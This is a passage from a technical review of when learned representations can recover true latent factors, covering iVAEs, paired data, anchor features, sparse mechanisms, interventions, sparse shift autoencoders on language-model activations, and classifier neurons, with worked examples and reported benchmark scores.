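
$$p(z|u)=\prod_i p_i(z_i|u)$$

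Suppose $u$ marks three stretches of a video. Both factors have variance 1 in the first stretch. The variance of size rises to 4 in the second, and the variance of brightness rises to 4 in the third. In the second stretch, the rotated latents have a correlation of −0.6. The model requires independent latents within each stretch, so the rotated code no longer fits.

A change in the means would not have ruled out the rotated code. If the mean of size moves from 0 to 3, the means of $w_1$ and $w_2$ move by 2.12 and −2.12, but the two latents stay independent with variance 1. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when the factors are Gaussian and $u$ changes only their means, the factors can be recovered only up to linear mixing. The rotated code also can't be ruled out if the two variances change but stay equal to each other.

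In the more favourable cases, the theorem guarantees that each factor can be recovered up to order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling. The function that produces the data can also be nonlinear, as long as different factor values give different noise-free outputs. If $k$ parameters describe each of $n$ factors' distributions, $u$ must take at least $nk+1$ values that change those parameters in sufficiently different ways. With two factors, $u$ needs at least three values if only the variances change, and five if the means change as well.

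Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial time series with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. They also used the iVAE to infer causal links between parts of the hippocampus from brain scans. The true factors in this data are unknown, so they compared the links with anatomy. Two of the links were anatomically impossible as direct connections but could be indirect effects.

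The guarantee requires unlimited data and successful training. It also fails if the factors remain dependent once $u$ is known. For example, knowing people's age groups would not separate height from foot length, because taller people have longer feet at any age. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed that the result covers discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to words, although a language model's activations are continuous.

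### Pairs that share some factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) assumes that the data come in pairs that share the values of some factors, with no labels identifying which factors are shared. Nearby video frames can supply such pairs, and *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot arm.

When two images differ only in size, by 1, the true code has the same brightness value for both. In the rotated code, $w_1$ rises by 0.71 and $w_2$ falls by 0.71, so neither latent keeps its value. This argument also rules out nonlinear mixtures, because a latent that stays constant whenever size alone changes cannot depend on size. With three factors, some pairs might share size and colour while others share brightness and colour. A latent that stays constant in both kinds of pair can depend only on colour.

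According to *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021), the training method estimates which latents a pair of images shares by picking those whose encoder distributions for the two images have the smallest KL divergence. Accounts differ on whether the method must be given the number of changed factors. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes it as requiring that number for every pair, which would be a modest form of labelling. Locatello and colleagues say they generally don't assume the number is known, although they keep it constant to simplify their theory.

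Their formal model draws the factors independently, but the argument above depends on what stays fixed within a pair, not on how often different combinations occur. This explains why Träuble and colleagues could use paired training on correlated images. Pairs would not help if two factors always changed together. For example, an object moving towards a lamp gets both larger in the image and brighter, so a video showing only this movement would never show either change alone.

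### Outputs that depend on one factor

Some data contain outputs that depend on a single factor, which Moran and colleagues call anchor features in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021). A "feature" here is an observed quantity, such as a word count. In a collection of articles, the counts of "referee" and "goalkeeper" might depend only on how much an article is about sport, "senate" and "ballot" only on politics, and "win" on both. Every article may involve both topics, since the sparsity is in which words each topic affects.

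When a code's latents are the sum and difference of the two topics, each word's count depends on both latents, so the code has no anchors. If a single latent determines how often "referee" occurs, that latent must depend only on sport. Anchors therefore identify the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

A method can find the anchors from the covariances between outputs, so nobody needs to name them in advance. In a simple linear case, the two topics have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, each anchor equals its topic plus independent noise, and "win" is the average of the topics plus noise. The covariance of "referee" is 1 with "goalkeeper", 0.75 with "win" and 0.5 with "senate", so the largest value identifies the other anchor for sport. Moran and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the covariances determine the anchors uniquely. If the topics were perfectly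 correlated, "referee" would have the same covariance with "senate" as with "goalkeeper", and the method would fail.

In practice, their sparse VAE learns which factors affect which outputs, using a prior that favours few links. It doesn't search the covariances, because that would require deciding how close two values must be to count as equal.

The assumption seems reasonable for word counts but poor for photographs, because enlarging an object changes many pixels and changing the light affects nearly all of them. It is also a poor fit for a language model's activations, because a feature's direction usually spreads over many neurons.

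### Sparse mechanisms and sparse tasks

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues on factors that influence few things. In a 2022 paper, Lachapelle and colleagues studied time-series data in which each factor depends on only a few factors from the previous time step, or in which an intervention affects only a few factors.

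Suppose that from one frame to the next, size keeps 0.9 of its value and brightness keeps 0.5, with fresh noise added to each. The true code needs two links, one from each factor to its own next value. The rotated code needs four, because the next value of each latent is 0.7 times its own previous value minus 0.2 times the other latent's. Preferring the code with fewer links therefore selects the true one. If both factors kept 0.9 of their value, the rotated code would also need only two links, and this preference could not distinguish the two codes. The assumption that links are few may also be false, since in some systems all the parts affect one another.

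Sparse effects can separate factors that an iVAE would otherwise recover only as mixtures. Suppose one action raises the mean of size by 3 and another raises the mean of brightness by 3. The true code then has two nonzero effects, while a rotated code that mixes size and brightness has four. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes an iVAE in which the extra variable shifts only the means of Gaussian latents. By the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues, that information alone would leave the factors mixed, so separating them also requires the shifts to be sparse.

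Lachapelle and colleagues applied the same idea to prediction tasks in 2023. If one task depends only on size and another only on brightness, predicting each takes one latent from the true code but two from the rotated code. A code that keeps the task predictors sparse should therefore match the factors, provided that the tasks use them in varied combinations, since two factors that are always used together stay mixed.

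### Interventions

An experimenter can also intervene to set a factor's value. The theory of pairs treats the second example in each pair as the result of intervening on some factors and leaving the rest unchanged. Experiments often give weaker information than such pairs. For example, measuring which genes are active in a cell usually destroys the cell, so researchers can compare groups of treated and untreated cells but not the same cell before and after treatment.

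Suppose the activity of gene A is a standard normal, and gene B equals 0.8 times A plus noise, so that B also has variance 1. An intervention replaces B with independent random values of the same variance. In a code with one latent for each gene, A's distribution stays the same and only the rule that produces B changes. In a code made of the sum and difference of A and B, the intervention alters both latents, changing their variances from 3.6 and 0.4 to 2 and 2. The assumption that an intervention alters only one rule therefore excludes this code.

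The assumption is about how many rules change, not how many distributions change. This matters because an intervention on A would also change the values of B, which depends on A, but would leave the rule linking them the same.

Side effects violate the assumption that each intervention changes only one factor. For example, a drug aimed at one gene may affect several. Genes that no experiment targets separately can also remain mixed. Steering a latent in a language model doesn't supply the extra information needed to recover the factors, because it is unclear whether the latent corresponds to a single factor.

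### Sparse codes of differences between activations

The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) from the four-concept steering study applies these ideas to differences between a language model's activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which each involve five concepts but differ in only three.

The method assumes that an activation $h$ is a linear function of the concepts, $h=Ac$. For two texts,

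$$h'-h=A(c'-c)=\sum_{i\ \text{changed}}a_i\,(c'_i-c_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the direction for concept $i$. Concepts that don't change cancel out. This is useful because, under superposition, no linear encoder could recover all the concepts from $h$. It can recover the changes if the directions of all the concepts that ever change in the data are linearly independent. Those directions needn't be nearly perpendicular, as the restricted isometry property requires.

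The SSAE has a linear encoder $r$ and a linear decoder $q$, each with a bias but without a ReLU. Writing $\delta=h'-h$, training solves

$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta-q(r(\delta))\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\,\|r(\delta)\|_0\le\beta$$

In practice, an L1 limit replaces the L0 limit. Joshi and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction alone recovers only linear mixtures of the changes. If $\beta$ also equals the true average number of changed concepts, the SSAE recovers each change up to order and scale. Each decoder direction is then a steering vector for one concept.

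The second step uses an argument from Lachapelle and colleagues that counts non-zero latents. Suppose every pair changes exactly two of three concepts, by random amounts. Each latent in the true code is non-zero in two-thirds of the pairs, so the average is 2 non-zero latents per pair. A latent that mixes two concepts is non-zero in every pair, because at least one of the two has changed and random amounts almost never cancel exactly. Replacing one clean latent with this mixture raises the average to 2.33, above the limit. The example also shows that the sparsity can be weak, since two of the three concepts change in every pair.

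This argument assumes that, for every concept, each of the others changes in at least one pair that leaves that concept unchanged. This excludes concepts that always change together. The condition fails at a correlation of 1, so the SSAE's theory does not predict the steady MCC observed up to that value, although Mueller and colleagues write that it does.

The amounts of change must also vary continuously. Joshi and colleagues note that a finite set of amounts breaks this condition, but most of their language data consist of contrasts such as masculine to feminine. Suppose equal numbers of pairs change only gender, only language, or both, always by 1 and in the same direction. The true code uses 1.33 latents on average. A code with one latent for the change in gender and another for the change in language minus the change in gender also uses 1.33, because the second latent is zero whenever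 both change. An L0 limit therefore can't distinguish the two codes. One of the datasets has these proportions, but its pairs run in both directions, so the true code uses fewer latents there. The L1 limit would also favour the true code in this example if the two concept directions were perpendicular and equally long.

Nobody knows the right $\beta$ for real text, so Joshi and colleagues choose it by how well different training runs agree. They also suggest that pairs can be made by sampling any two texts at random. That would make data easy to collect, but it could undermine the guarantee. In a large random collection, almost every concept changes in some pair, so the number of changing concepts may exceed the number of dimensions.

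The SSAE's MCC was at least 0.99 on artificial vectors that met the assumptions, even when up to seven of ten factors changed at once. A linear baseline scored between 0.77 and 0.87. The table gives MCCs for activations from Gemma-2-2B. The first four datasets are lists of 100 to 200 word pairs.

| What changes within a pair | SSAE | Public SAE | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English or French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
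| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| English–French or English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The SSAE beat the other unsupervised methods on every dataset. Its largest advantage was on the two kinds of translation, which Joshi and colleagues designed to be correlated. That advantage almost disappeared on Pythia-70M, where the SSAE scored 0.71 and a public SAE 0.70, but the public SAE did better on sycophancy in that model, at 0.49 against 0.43. Labels still helped more than pairs on the four more realistic datasets.

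In a separate comparison on the word lists, the SSAE's MCC was 0.99 when it had exactly as many latents as changing concepts, but 0.70 to 0.76 when it had more. However, its decoder directions matched the true changes in activations better with the extra latents, so a higher MCC did not mean better directions for steering.

Joshi and colleagues also learned an English-to-French direction on words for occupations and tested it on words for household objects, where it worked better than the directions from SAEs. In another test, the SSAE's gender direction made Gemma write female pronouns at a lower steering strength than the public SAE's did. Counting pronouns doesn't show whether steering had side effects like those Mueller and colleagues found.

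### Enough neurons, or sparse enough factors

Class labels can also help to identify factors while a network learns to predict them. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when the neurons of an ordinary classifier recover the factors behind its inputs. They assume that an unknown invertible function turns $n$ factors into the input, and that the true class probabilities are

$$p(y|z)=\mathrm{softmax}(W^*z)$$

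The log-odds between any two classes are then a weighted sum of the factors. Let $n'$ be the number of these sums that are linearly independent, which is the rank of $W^*$ after centring its rows. The network computes $m$ neurons $h(z)$ and applies a linear readout to them.

If $m\ge n'$, the neurons of the best possible classifier are linear in the factors, apart from any activity that the readout ignores. A classifier that matches the true probabilities must also match their log-odds. If the log-odds of cat against dog are $2 \times \text{size} - \text{brightness}$, then some weighted sum of the neurons must equal that quantity on every image. Enough such equations rule out nonlinear distortions. Linear mixtures are still possible, because the readout can undo a rotation.

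If $m<n'$, the neurons cannot carry all the sums, and the best encoder is almost always nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with eight relevant sums and between two and ten neurons. A nonlinear encoder fitted better than a linear one with two, four or six neurons. With eight or more neurons, both fitted almost perfectly.

Recovering single factors instead of mixtures takes further assumptions, and one set of them ensures that each neuron represents its own factor. There must be as many neurons as factors, and neither factors nor activations may be negative. Within each class, every factor must follow an exponential distribution, so its values are usually small but almost never exactly zero. The network must also have the lowest energy, defined as mean squared activation, among the best-fitting classifiers with the same total within-class variance.

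The rotated code fails because $w_2$ is sometimes negative, and the non-negative mixtures are excluded because they have higher energy. Take two independent exponential factors with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that copies one factor has an energy of $1+1^2=2$. A neuron that computes 0.8 times one factor plus 0.6 times the other also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.4, so its energy is $1+1.4^2=2.96$. Mixing positive factors raises the mean, and therefore the energy, without adding variance.

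Zhou and Klindt trained networks with five neurons on five factors and 100 classes. All of them recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. In the main comparison, neurons came to match individual factors only in networks with a ReLU output trained on exponential factors, and only slowly. Within a million updates, 3 of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90 without weight decay, which penalises large weights, while all 10 reached it with the strongest weight decay.

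The assumption about the sign of the factors mattered more than the one about the sign of the activations. With strong weight decay, a linear output that allowed negative activations still scored 0.97. But flipping the sign of the factors at random 10 per cent of the time lowered the MCC from 0.99 to 0.77, and flipping it half the time lowered it to 0.05. Many natural factors, such as an object's direction of motion, can take either sign.

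The other route requires factors $z$ that are sparse in the usual sense, with at most $k$ of $n$ non-zero on any input. The labels must depend on $z$ only through a smaller set of $n'$ measurements, $A^*z$, and the spark of $A^*$ must exceed $2k$. Zhou and Klindt prove that a network with at least $n'$ neurons learns a projection $A$ that maps two factor vectors to the same activation exactly when $A^*$ maps them to the same measurements. Since $A^*$ maps different $k$-sparse vectors to different measurements, $A$ also keeps them distinct, and each activation has only one $k$-sparse code.

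They present this as an explanation for the success of SAEs, but the theorem only shows that the sparse code is unique once $A$ is known. An SAE also has to learn $A$ from activations alone, which is the hardest part of its task. In their experiment with 16 factors and eight measurements, sparse coding with a known $A$ was nearly perfect for one, two or three active factors. When a dictionary-learning method had to learn $A$ itself, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active factor and fell as more became active.

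The compression in the theorem also comes from the task, not from a shortage of neurons. If the next word in a text depends on more independent sums of factors than a language model has dimensions, the theorem about nonlinear encoders applies instead.

Zhou and Klindt also looked for indirect evidence in real networks. If neurons recover true factors, the most interpretable neurons in one model should have close counterparts in another. This held in all 12 comparisons between vision models and more weakly between language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Even the clear results only weakly support the theory, since two networks could learn the same interpretable mixture of factors.

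### What researchers can check on real data

The proofs concern factors that nobody observes, so most checks test the learned code or the way researchers collected the data.

| Extra information | Possible check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Time or class | Are the latents independent within each class? | Whether the true factors are |
| Pairs | Do some latents stay constant within pairs? | Whether some factors always change together |
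| Anchors | Do groups of outputs have the expected covariances? | Whether a group depends on one factor or on several that always occur together |
| Sparse mechanisms or tasks | Do few links predict as well as many? | Whether the real links are sparse |
| Interventions | Does an independent measurement show unintended effects? | Effects that nobody measured |
| Differences between activations | Does the same change in a text always shift activations in the same direction? | How many concepts change across the data |
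| Classification | Does a linear readout fit the class probabilities? | Whether the factors are non-negative or sparse |

A failed check is usually more informative than a passed one. If no code gives independent latents within each class, either the assumption is wrong or training has failed. A code that does give them could still mix the true factors, as can happen with Gaussian factors when only their means change. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their account is whether a true sparse process underlies real data, and suggest that this question may be philosophical.

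Researchers can test a code more strictly by applying it to a kind of change that was not among its training pairs or interventions, such as rewriting sentences in the past tense. If the code has a latent for tense, that latent should account for most of the difference between the two versions, while a mixed code would spread the difference across several latents. The test requires changing one concept and leaving the others fixed, which is easier for tense than for honesty. A code that passes for tense could still mix two concepts that nobody thought to vary separately.
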